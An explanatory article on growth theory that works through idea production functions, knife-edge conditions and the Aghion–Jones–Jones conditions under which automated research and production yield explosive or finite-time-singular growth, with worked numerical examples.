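# When automated research produces a finite-time singularity in growth models

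## How ideas enter a growth model, and what a finite-time singularity is

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over the years. In most modern versions, growth ultimately comes from new ideas, which people produce. Economists now also study what happens in these models when machines do the research. For some parameter values, the model has a finite-time singularity, meaning that output reaches infinity at a definite date. For others, growth holds steady or fades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) state in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth explodes if the feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which are the older part of the theory.

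### Output, capital, labour and ideas

Output (Y) is everything an economy produces in a year. Capital (K) is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment that people have built up by not consuming all of that output. Labour (L) is the number of workers. A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output, and a common choice is

Y = K^(1/3) (A L)^(2/3)

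Here A is the stock of ideas, which measures how effective each worker is. The exponent of one third on capital matches the share of income that goes to owners of capital in rich countries. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2020), notes that this share has long stayed near that level.

Suppose first that A never changes. An owner can double output by building a second factory and staffing it with the same kind of workers, so doubling K and L together doubles Y. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers now have to run all of them. Raising output by another 26% takes another doubling, which requires twice as many new machines as the first. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that if an economy grows only by accumulating capital in this way, its output per person must eventually stop growing.

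Ideas escape the problem because they are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), an account of the work that earned Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, in which salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. A packet of salts can treat only one child, but the recipe can be used to treat any number. Similarly, a new computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made millions of workers more productive at once. Patents and trade secrets can still keep people from using a nonrival idea, and ideas can be lost, as concrete was after ancient Rome.

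A second factory needs new machines and workers but can use the same design, so doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, the formula above gives 3.2 times the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale in ideas and other inputs taken together. Because everyone can use the same idea at once, as with the Pythagorean theorem, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head.

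### The idea production function

None of this explains where A comes from. The standard equation, whose general form Jones introduced in 1995, is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

The left-hand side is the yearly increase in the stock of ideas. R is research input, which is the number of researchers in the original version but could also be a quantity of AI systems. The constant δ sets the scale and reflects factors such as the skill of a typical researcher or the quality of the laboratories. The model's behavior depends mainly on the two exponents.

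The first parameter, λ, measures how much discovery increases when more people search at once. Two friends looking for lost keys in a flat seldom find them twice as fast as one, because they search some of the same places. Economists call this stepping on toes, and it makes λ less than 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make each other more productive, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do.

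The spillover parameter φ measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones. Existing ideas can make discovery easier, as when a microscope lets a biologist find things that would otherwise be out of reach. They can also make it harder, because the easiest ideas tend to be found first. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger, negative if the second is stronger, and zero if the two cancel. When φ is negative, a larger stock of ideas slows the arrival of new ones.

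A positive φ may sound like enough for growth to sustain itself, but it isn't. Living standards depend on the percentage growth of A, so divide both sides of the equation by A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(φ−1)

where g_A is the growth rate of ideas. Take φ = 0.5. When A has quadrupled, a given research staff produces twice as many ideas a year as before, yet this is twice as many on top of a stock four times the size, so the growth rate has halved. Whenever φ is below 1, proportional progress takes ever more research. This is what economists mean when they write that ideas are getting harder to find. (Many papers write the exponent as 1 − β, in which case β = 1 − φ.)

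A is an index of how productive ideas have made the economy, and it can diverge from any count of discoveries. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, and a day later the maintainers withdrew three after somebody found a sign error. How much the remaining 719 add to A depends on what other people can check, understand and use, and nobody has measured that.

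### Balanced growth

If research input stays constant and φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero as A rises. If φ equals 1, as Romer assumed, constant research gives constant growth. Historically, research input has grown a great deal while productivity growth has stayed roughly level or declined, which fits a model with φ below 1 and rising research input better than either of these cases. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because their exponential growth depends on an outside factor, usually population growth.

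The steady rate follows in two steps. For g_A to stay constant, the product R^λ A^(φ−1) must stay constant. Its first factor grows at the rate λ g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research input, and its second factor shrinks at the rate (1 − φ) g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ g_R / (1 − φ)

A path like this, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate, is called a balanced growth path. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is called the returns to research, written r. It is the number of times the stock of ideas doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input.

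Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of φ = −2.1 for the economy as a whole, from work by Bloom and colleagues. If λ = 1 and research input grows by 4% a year, the stock of ideas grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. The returns to research are 0.32, so research input must double roughly three times for the stock of ideas to double once. Research input doubles every 17 years and the stock of ideas every 54.

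If research input stops growing, the growth rate falls by half within 25 years and to a third of its old value within 50, even though just as many researchers are still making discoveries. A one-off doubling of the number of researchers permanently leaves the stock of ideas about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate drifts back to 1.3%. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives the same distinction between growth and level effects in a model with capital, where population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and the share of resources in research mostly determine the level of output.

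The economy drifts back to the balanced path because, when A has run ahead of research input, the factor A^(φ−1) is low and growth slows until research catches up. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* also warns that this correction can overshoot, and that under stronger conditions the economy then cycles around the balanced path instead of settling on it. Slower departures from the path seem to matter more in practice. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones argues that the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, a better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of effort in research. Those sources can run out, and growth could then slow markedly.

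### A loop in one variable

So far, research input has come from outside the equation. More ideas make an economy richer without by themselves producing more researchers. But in Michael Kremer's 1993 model of very long-run history, people produce ideas and ideas make it possible to feed more people, so growth speeds up as population rises. This is consistent with his finding that growth rates over the past million years were roughly proportional to population. The loop from people to ideas and back required extra output to lead to extra people, which no longer happens in rich countries.

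Machines could close the loop between output and ideas again because they are an accumulable factor, an input that can be increased by investing output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that this is the source of explosive growth, because nonrival ideas give increasing returns, and once machines can do all of the research, those returns apply to inputs that the economy can build. Good had already reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He called the consequence an "intelligence explosion".

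The simplest version lets research input rise in proportion to A. Replace R by a multiple of A in the idea production function, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(λ+φ). Choose units so that A starts at 1, and the whole system shrinks to one equation:

dA/dt = g0 A^(1+ε), with ε = λ + φ − 1

Here g0 is the growth rate at the start. ε is positive exactly when λ exceeds 1 − φ, which is the same condition as r exceeding 1. The economy-wide figures above give ε = −2.1, so the loop fizzles. Li and colleagues illustrate their results with estimates for AI software that give ε = 0.39.

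To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrate from the starting date. The result is A^(−ε) = 1 − ε g0 t, or

A(t) = (1 − ε g0 t)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = 1/(ε g0). Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, A grows without bound as the bracket approaches zero, passing every finite level before t*. With a starting growth rate of 2% a year, t* is 100 years away for ε = 0.5 and 50 years away for ε = 1.

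| ε | Growth rate in year 25 | Growth rate in year 45 | Growth rate in year 90 | A in year 45 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 | none |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 20% | 3.3 | year 100 |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | past the date | 10 | year 50 |

At ε = 0, the loop produces ordinary exponential growth, with A doubling every 35 years. When ε is negative, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At ε = −0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years and the second takes 59. When ε is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last. At ε = 1, the first three take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and the times for all later doublings keep the total from exceeding 50 years. The singularity is simply this infinite number of doublings in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek work through the same halving pattern for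 φ = 2 with a constant number of researchers, where ε is also 1.

Most of the acceleration comes shortly before the singularity, so annual statistics would show very little of it for most of the period. When ε is positive, the growth rate is 1/(εT), where T is the number of years left before the singularity. At ε = 1, growth is 4% a year with 25 years left, 10% with ten years left and 100% with one year left.

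The date of the blow-up is less certain than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the 4.5 months describe the growth rate at the starting moment, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months, and the first doubling takes only (1 − 2^(−ε))/(ε g0), or 3.9 months, because growth is already speeding up. If instead A takes 4.5 months to double for the first time, the blow-up comes after 19 months. They then replace smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random. This leaves the threshold at ε = 0 but turns the date into a range. When each discovery improves A by 1%, the blow-up falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months nine times out of ten; when each one doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Even for an observer who knows all the parameters, uncertainty about the remaining time stays a constant fraction of that time right up to the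 end. These figures illustrate the mathematics, and Li and colleagues do not present any of them as a forecast.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which is the finite-time singularity proper, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

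A growth rate that starts at 2% and doubles every 25 years is a Type I explosion. It reaches 32% in year 100 and 512% in year 200, which is absurdly high but still finite. The path with ε = 1 also starts at 2% and reaches 4% in year 25, so those two figures alone can't distinguish the paths. By year 50, the first economy is growing at 8%, while the second's growth rate has gone to infinity.

Popular writing on "the singularity" mixes up Type I and Type II events. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the date around 2045, as expecting only Type I. In the power-law equation above, any acceleration driven by A alone is Type II. This result comes partly from the choice of a power law, and other growth functions allow Type I.

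### What a singularity in a model means

Infinite output is physically impossible, and the people who build these models know it. Trammell and Korinek treat the explosive cases as benchmarks that an economy might resemble for a while, until it runs into limits such as land or energy that have not recently constrained it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity will really go to infinity. He reports that researchers usually expect the model to stop matching reality sometime before t*. He compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model often marks the point at which something the model omits must become important.

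Ord argues that the growth equation can still be useful even though it is wrong at the end. Exponential growth is a good description of the early part of many S-curves, even though they later level off. Similarly, a curve that heads for infinity may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the rise happens in that time. This seems right, but it depends on the limit lying far above the starting point, which the growth equation cannot establish.

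In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population data and dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who published a month before that date, note that the world's population is still finite. The curve had fitted two millennia of data reasonably well, but it must have stopped matching the actual population some time before the predicted singularity.

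A blow-up date is best read as the latest date until which the model could describe an economy. Davidson and colleagues report a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. That simulation could therefore describe an economy for six years at most. It is more useful to ask how much faster the economy would be growing by the time the simulation stopped describing it.

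In the one-variable equation, the growth rate reached before a physical limit depends strongly on ε. Suppose the equation holds until A is 100 times its starting level, when a physical limit stops A from growing further. Just before that, the growth rate is 2% times 100^ε. For ε = 1 this is 200% a year, in year 49. For ε = 0.5 it is 20%, in year 90. For ε = 0.1 the equation still has a singularity, in year 500, but A reaches the limit around year 185, when growth has risen from 2% to only 3.2%.

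## Why steady exponential growth needs an exact parameter value

Romer's model of 1990 sets φ to exactly 1. Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt, published models with the same property over the next two years. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, reduces all of them to one equation for the growth rate of ideas:

g_A = δ R

Here R is the number of researchers. Each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of ideas, however large that stock is, so a constant research staff sustains a constant growth rate forever. A subsidy that permanently moves more workers into research permanently raises the growth rate.

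### Slightly above and slightly below 1

If φ = 1, an economy with a constant research staff that starts out growing at 2% a year keeps growing at that rate. For other values of φ, its growth rate after t years follows from the one-variable equation with ε = φ − 1. The table compares the constant-staff case with one in which research input grows by 4% a year, roughly the pace at which the number of American researchers grew after 1950. In both cases λ is 1.

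| φ | Growth in year 100, constant research | Growth in year 400, constant research | Growth in year 50, research growing 4% a year | Eventual growth, research growing 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 11% | levels off at 40% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 15% | rises without bound (Type I) |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | 10% | 22% | infinite in year 76 (Type II) |

With constant research input, growth is steady only at φ = 1. At φ = 0.9 it falls towards zero, and at φ = 1.1 output becomes infinite in year 500. But the three economies diverge slowly and would be hard to tell apart for the first century or so. If research input really were constant, a φ near 1 would therefore give nearly steady growth over that period.

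This reassurance no longer holds when research input grows. At φ = 1, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Lowering φ to 0.9 prevents this, but growth still reaches 11% by year 50, a rate no rich country has come close to sustaining.

### Jones's test

In the φ = 1 models, doubling the population while keeping the same share of it in research doubles the growth rate of income per person. Economists call this a scale effect, and Jones tested it against a century of data.

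An economist in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have made a forecast only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987.

The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Jones compared these numbers with the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. Productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and trended downward in France and Japan.

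If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, a fivefold increase should have raised American growth to around 9% a year. Jones's averages are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Even an increase at the top of that range would only double the growth rate. Duplicated work lowers the prediction, but at λ = 0.5 growth should still have more than doubled, which is above the range.

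Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit, but pooling the four countries that Jones examined leaves the same mismatch because researcher numbers rose in all of them. Some other force could have cancelled the scale effect only by holding growth back more strongly every year, at just the right pace, and Jones could not think of a plausible candidate.

Jones also considered φ = 1 arbitrary, because nothing about research implies that spillovers have exactly the strength needed for steady growth. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that detailed observations have not yet confirmed this value. Jones's model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) keeps Romer's account of research but lets φ fall below 1, which makes the model semi-endogenous. A research subsidy then has no permanent effect on the growth rate.

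### Product lines that absorb the extra research

Several economists disliked losing the link between policy and long-run growth, and looked for another way to remove the scale effect. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1995) uses the example of contraception. A larger market can support more types of contraceptive, and the average consumer gains from the choice. But each type needs its own research to keep improving, so total research can rise without any type improving faster. Peretto, Dinopoulos and Thompson, and Aghion and Howitt developed the same idea.

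Let Q be the number of product lines. What matters for growth is then research per line:

g_A = δ (R/Q)^λ A^(φ−1)

These models keep φ = 1 and let Q rise in proportion to the population. Doubling the population doubles both the researchers and the lines they work on, so the number of researchers per line doesn't change and growth stays the same. Growth again depends on the share of resources that goes into research.

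Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that the cancellation requires another exact value. If the number of lines is proportional to L^κ, where L is population, the models work as intended only when κ = 1. If κ is smaller, research per line keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If κ is larger, research per line dwindles until only population growth sustains income growth. Critics call the joint requirement that φ = 1 and κ = 1 a double knife-edge.

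Ha and Howitt (2006) argue in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that American data support an exact value. The growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two thirds after 1953. If φ were well below 1, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it showed no trend over the half-century. The share of GDP spent on R&D, which should affect productivity growth under the product-line theory, stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% every year from 1957 to 2000. When Ha and Howitt fitted the product-line and semi-endogenous models to earlier years and forecast the rest, the product-line model's average error was about half as large.

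This evidence has weaknesses. Without space and defence research, the share of GDP spent on R&D rises steadily and growth in the number of researchers no longer falls significantly. This fits Jones's theory better, although the product-line model still forecasts more accurately. The data also end in 2000, after productivity growth had been rising for 25 years, which favours the less pessimistic theory. Bloom and colleagues later found that research productivity was falling within particular technologies, which the spread of research across more product lines cannot explain.

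Jones can explain the steady growth by temporary sources, such as the rising share of effort that goes into research. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers doing R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993. According to Ha and Howitt, temporary factors account for about 80% of American growth in the second half of the twentieth century in his model. The steadiness of growth would then be partly luck, which is a little awkward for a theory whose main evidence is that steadiness.

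### An exact condition in every model

Jones's repair also requires an exact condition. Growiec, in *Warunki zrównoważonego wzrostu gospodarczego*, calls a condition "knife-edge" if its set of solutions has no interior, as with a single linear equation in several parameters. Starting from any solution, an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can break the condition.

In *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, Growiec builds on results by Li and Christiaans to argue that every model with positive balanced growth requires some condition on its parameters to hold exactly. Finding such a condition is therefore no reason to reject a particular model. His 2010 paper, *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extends the result to other regular patterns, such as logistic growth.

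Exponential growth requires some quantity X to follow dX/dt = cX, in which the exponent on X is exactly 1. In Romer's model, X is the stock of ideas. Growiec (2010) points out that X can also be the labour force, L, if a further mechanism turns population growth into growth of output per person. Semi-endogenous models take this route and assume dL/dt = nL, where n is the population growth rate. If the exponent on L were 0.9, the growth rates of population and ideas would fall toward zero. If it were 1.1, the population would become infinite at a finite date.

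The exponent of 1 is easier to defend for people than for ideas, because two identical countries have twice as many births as one. But this defence holds only if families keep having the same number of children as the population grows and becomes richer, and in practice family size has changed.

In models of automation, the condition can apply to yet another variable. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, people still do some of the tasks needed to produce goods, and growth approaches a constant rate if the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In this case, the linear equation describes the shrinking set of human tasks.

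Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) dispute the charge of fragility, arguing that growth theory based on innovation is more general than it appears. Even so, it is worth asking which quantity in a constant-growth model has the exponent of 1, and whether anything justifies that value besides the wish for a steady path.

### What the critique means for automated research

If a forecast takes φ = 1 and the number of AI researchers doubles every year, growth also doubles every year, from 2% to 64% in five years. But the same equation failed when the researchers were people, and replacing them with machines does not fix it. With λ = 1 and the economy-wide estimate of φ = −2.1, the same annual doubling of researchers raises growth to about 22% a year, where it stays. That rate would be extraordinary but not an explosion, and sustaining it would take a thousandfold increase in AI researchers every decade.

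*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly criticizes two forecasts of explosive growth, one by Davidson and one by Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on endogenous growth theory, particularly the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital alone. Jones rejected that model too, because investment in equipment rose from just over 4% of GDP to more than 7% in four large economies after 1950, and growth did not rise with it. He estimated that higher investment lifts growth for eight to ten years at most.

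This is good evidence about economies in which people do most of the work, but much weaker evidence about one in which machines do all of it. In that economy, doubling the factories and robots would double output, so capital would have an exponent of 1 without any coincidence in the parameter values. The AK model by itself also gives only a constant growth rate, so explosive growth requires some other mechanism.

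A feedback loop can produce an explosion without requiring φ = 1. If output or better technology can produce more researchers, growth accelerates whenever the loop strength, γ, exceeds 1. In the one-variable loop, the condition was λ > 1 − φ. At λ = 0.8, every φ above 0.2 satisfies it, and a small error in either parameter doesn't change the outcome unless the true values are close to the threshold. Jones's evidence that φ is below 1 therefore does not rule out this kind of explosion.

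Automation also changes which outcome is the exact case. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* derives a condition that any balanced path must satisfy when output pays for research:

G_A^p = G_L^q

G_A and G_L are the yearly growth factors of ideas and population (1.02 means growth of 2%), and p and q are combinations of the model's exponents. When the population is growing, a range of parameter values gives steady growth. If the population is constant, or if labour no longer matters in either production or research, the right-hand side equals 1, and ideas can grow at a constant positive rate only if p is exactly zero. When ideas make workers more effective, as in the standard production function, p = 0 means λ = 1 − φ, which is the threshold of the one-variable loop.

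Once machines do all the research and no outside input keeps growing, these models predict that growth will either fade or accelerate, except on the boundary between the two, where it stays constant. Jones's critique doesn't establish which side of that boundary the economy would be on, because that depends on the actual sizes of λ and φ.

Near the boundary, growth looks steady for longer when it starts at a lower rate. At ε = 0.1 or −0.1, the departure from steady growth takes about 500 years for an economy that starts at 2% a year, but only ten years for a technology that improves at 100% a year. Treating growth as roughly constant may therefore be harmless for the whole economy but badly misleading for AI software.

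Growth can accelerate without an exact parameter value, but reaching infinity requires one. If A has a ceiling M, the loop becomes dA/dt = g0 A^(1+ε) (1 − A/M), and A reaches infinity only if 1/M is exactly zero. With any finite ceiling there is no singularity, but at ε = 0.5 the growth rate still rises until A reaches a third of the ceiling.

### How far product lines would damp an AI explosion

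More product lines might absorb the work of AI researchers, as they are supposed to have absorbed the work of human researchers, but this depends on what makes the number of lines grow. Ha and Howitt list several quantities that could drive this growth because they grow at the same rate as population in the long run. These include population itself, human capital (the number of workers times their average skill) and output divided by A.

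If the number of lines follows the human population, ten times as many AI researchers means ten times as much research per line, and with φ = 1 growth explodes as it does in Romer's equation. But this version fits the past poorly, because the number of American researchers per worker rose significantly between 1950 and 2000 while productivity growth did not.

If the number of product lines grows with output, growth depends on the share of GDP that goes to research, which averaged 2.4%. If AI makes it worthwhile to raise that share to 24%, productivity growth rises from its average of 1.4% to 14% with λ = 1, or to 4.4% with λ = 0.5. Growth then stays at the new rate, and it has an upper limit because the share cannot exceed 100%. This version of the model therefore rules out an explosion, provided that a given share of GDP keeps producing the same rate of progress. Ha and Howitt assume that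 the cost of innovation rises as technology advances, at a rate that exactly offsets the gains from higher productivity. If AI cut the cost of research faster than that, growth would rise even at a constant share.

A version in which the number of lines follows human capital fits the U.S. data about equally well. When research is measured as spending divided by A, research per line again shows no significant trend. Human capital and output divided by A grew at similar rates in those decades, so the data can hardly separate the two versions. Their predictions would differ if machines took over the production of goods, because output could then grow much faster than human capital. In that case, research per line would rise if the number of lines followed human capital, but not if it followed output.

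The number of lines might also grow with research, but less than proportionally. If it rises as R^κ in the loop where research input grows in proportion to A, ε becomes λ(1 − κ) + φ − 1. With λ and φ both equal to 1 and initial growth of 2%, the blow-up comes in year 50 if κ is 0, year 100 if κ is 0.5 and year 500 if κ is 0.9. Only κ = 1 prevents it. When φ is below 1, much less dilution is enough to prevent a blow-up. At λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, the loop blows up in year 167 without dilution, but growth slows over time if κ is 0.5.

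Ha and Howitt expect more product lines because a larger population contains more people who can enter an industry with a new product. AI systems might do this too, by designing new products or running new firms, and their research would then spread over more lines. *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* describes a version of the theory in which each firm does its own R&D instead of adding to a shared pool of knowledge. Research would be diluted least where a few firms improve a few general-purpose systems, because adding AI researchers there would add hardly any product lines.

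## The Aghion–Jones–Jones conditions for explosive growth

In the one-variable loop, research input rises in step with the stock of ideas, so only λ and φ matter. But an economy has to build the machines that do its research, and how fast it can build them depends on how much of its goods production still needs people. Aghion and colleagues therefore track capital and ideas separately, in examples that differ in which tasks machines have taken over. The economy saves a constant share s of its output and turns it into machines, while a share w of the existing machines wears out every year:

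dK/dt = sY − wK

### Machines make all the goods

Capital no longer has diminishing returns once machines can do every task in production, including building other machines. Output then follows the AK model:

Y = A K

Trammell and Korinek read A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The capital stock grows at the rate sA − w. If A itself grows at a rate g that comes from outside the model, output grows at

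g_Y = g + sA − w

Suppose a machine worth $1 million produces $300,000 of goods a year, the economy saves 25% of its output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and A grows by 1% a year. Output grows by 3.5% a year at first. After 70 years, A has doubled and output grows by 11% a year. After 140 years, output grows by 26% a year. The growth rate has no upper limit but is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

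This can happen without exponential growth in A. Trammell (2023) points out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* that a constant number of human researchers is enough, because they keep adding to A without limit even as their progress slows. In their published reply to the reviews, Aghion and colleagues agreed with all of his points. The explosion can be very slow, though. With φ = −2.1 and the other figures as before, growth takes about 240 years to reach 10% and about 2,300 years to reach 25%.

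### Machines do all the research

Now let people make all the goods while machines do all the research, with λ equal to 1:

Y = A L

dA/dt = K A^φ

Aghion and colleagues show that output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0. Ignoring wear, the two growth rates are

g_A = (K/A) A^φ

g_K = sL (A/K)

When the growth rates g_A and g_K are multiplied, K cancels and the product is sL A^φ. If φ is positive, this product rises without limit as ideas accumulate. If A and K always grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant and so would g_K, but g_A would keep rising with A^φ, contradicting the assumption of equal rates. Ideas must therefore eventually grow faster than capital. From then on, the square of g_A is larger than the product, so g_A is larger than a constant times A^(φ/2). A growth rate that rises with any positive power of A leads to a blow-up, as in the one-variable loop.

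The threshold is also the same as in the one-variable loop, where ε equals φ when λ is 1. Having to save up for the machines only slows the approach to the singularity. At φ = 1/2, ideas on the path to the singularity grow at the rate 4/T, where T is the number of years left, compared with 2/T in the one-variable loop. If ideas are growing by 4% a year, the singularity is therefore 100 years away instead of 50.

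The economy-wide estimate of −2.1 is far below the threshold, so on this evidence automating research alone would not produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if returns to research are one third, automating research would raise long-run growth only from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

### Machines do part of the work in both

Machines are likely to take over some tasks in both goods production and research before they take over all the tasks in either. Aghion and colleagues describe this with a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which output depends on many tasks, and machines do a share *a* of them while people do the rest. Trammell and Korinek show that if the machines are spread evenly over their tasks and the workers over theirs, the model reduces to a formula with two inputs, capital and labor, in which the exponent on capital is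 *a*. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 41% if they do half of the tasks, and by 68% if they do three quarters.

Economists call a formula of this type Cobb–Douglas. It implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so more machines can always make up for a shortage of workers, although it takes more and more of them. With the same kind of formula for research, the model becomes

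Y = A^η K^a L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b S^λ A^φ

Here b is the share of research tasks that machines do, and S is the number of human researchers, which stays constant, as does L. The exponent η measures how strongly output responds to ideas. At η = 1, doubling the stock of ideas doubles what the same machines and workers produce. (Aghion and colleagues write α, β and σ for a, b and η.)

We can find out when growth explodes by tracing a 1% increase in ideas through the model's feedback loop. The increase first raises output by η%. At a constant saving rate, the capital stock eventually rises by η% as well, which raises output by another aη%. Some of this extra output is invested in still more capital. In total, output rises by η/(1 − a)%.

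More capital then speeds up research. A capital stock that is 1% larger makes ideas arrive b% faster, but ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and the gain is used up once the stock is b/(1 − φ)% larger. Multiplying the two effects gives the loop strength:

γ = η b / [(1 − a)(1 − φ)]

The original 1% increase in ideas leads to a further increase of γ%, which leads to one of γ²%, and so on. These increases shrink and have a finite sum if γ is below 1, but each is larger than the last if γ is above 1.

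The algebra gives the same answer. If capital stays proportional to output, both are proportional to A^(η/(1−a)). Substituting this into the idea production function makes g_A proportional to A^((1−φ)(γ−1)), which is the one-variable loop with ε = (1 − φ)(γ − 1). For φ below 1, ε is positive exactly when γ exceeds 1. The research-only example is the special case with a = 0, b = 1 and η = 1, where γ = 1/(1 − φ), which exceeds 1 when φ is positive.

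A singularity can occur with both a and b below 1. The fixed number of workers causes diminishing returns to capital, but ideas can outweigh this if they raise output enough and enough of the extra output goes into machines that find more ideas. If production and research are each half automated (a = b = 1/2) and φ = 1/2, then γ equals 2η, so there is a singularity whenever η is above 1/2.

The condition on γ determines whether there is a singularity, but not how soon it comes. In the same example with η = 1, γ is 2. Ignoring depreciation, output on the path to the singularity then grows at the rate 7/T, where T is the number of years left. If output is growing by 2% a year, the singularity is 350 years away, even with γ as high as 2.

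### How much automation the condition requires

φ = 1/2 is much more favourable to explosive growth than the economy-wide estimate of φ = −2.1. With that estimate and η = 1, γ is b/[3.1(1 − a)]. If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share must exceed 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, for growth to be explosive. A higher share in one can offset a lower share in the other, as the table shows for η = 1.

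| Share of goods tasks that machines do | Share of research tasks needed, φ = −2.1 | Share needed, φ = 0 | Share needed, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | impossible | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | impossible | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 78% | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 99% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |

At φ = −2.1, fully automating research produces explosive growth only once machines also do 68% of the tasks in goods production. At φ = 0.5, an economy would be at the threshold if machines did a third of the tasks in both research and goods production. If machines do roughly that much today, the absence of accelerating growth is a reason to doubt that φ is that high for the economy as a whole.

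The estimate of −2.1 assumes that λ is 1, but the 76% figure doesn't depend on this. If research input combines machines and people, and duplication reduces the value of both, the exponent on capital in research is λb instead of b. The loop strength is then r η b/(1 − a), where r is the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek note that the available data can identify the ratio r but not the two parameters in it. The calculation uses only the ratio, so it doesn't require a separate value for λ.

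Growth also rises sharply before the economy reaches the threshold for a singularity. Suppose the numbers of workers and researchers both grow by 1% a year, with φ = −2.1, λ = 1 and the same share of tasks automated in production and research. When machines do a third of the tasks, income per person eventually grows by 0.6% a year. This rises to 1.6% at 60% of the tasks, 4.3% at 70%, and 40% at 75%. An economy just short of the threshold would therefore still eventually grow extremely fast, though it might take a long time to reach that rate.

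As the automated share of goods production approaches 100%, the automated share of research needed for a singularity falls towards zero, however negative φ is. Trammell concludes that full automation of both sectors always gives a Type II explosion. He thinks this could have been the chapter's main result, although Aghion and colleagues do not quite state it. The one-variable loop with φ = −2.1 fizzled because research input rose only in proportion to ideas. When machines make all the goods, including more machines, research input can grow fast enough relative to the stock of ideas to overcome any fixed rate at which ideas get harder to find. This assumes that there are always more ideas to find and that each one keeps raising output.

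The result also depends on what ideas improve. In the standard production function, ideas make only workers more effective, so η equals 1 − a. The factor 1 − a then cancels, and γ is b/(1 − φ). Automating goods production no longer helps, because it leaves less and less work for ideas to improve. With φ = −2.1, even full automation of research gives a γ of only 0.32. Keeping η at 1 seems more reasonable for a heavily automated economy, in which most new ideas would probably improve machines. But the 76% figure depends on this assumption, which concerns technology that nobody has been able to observe yet.

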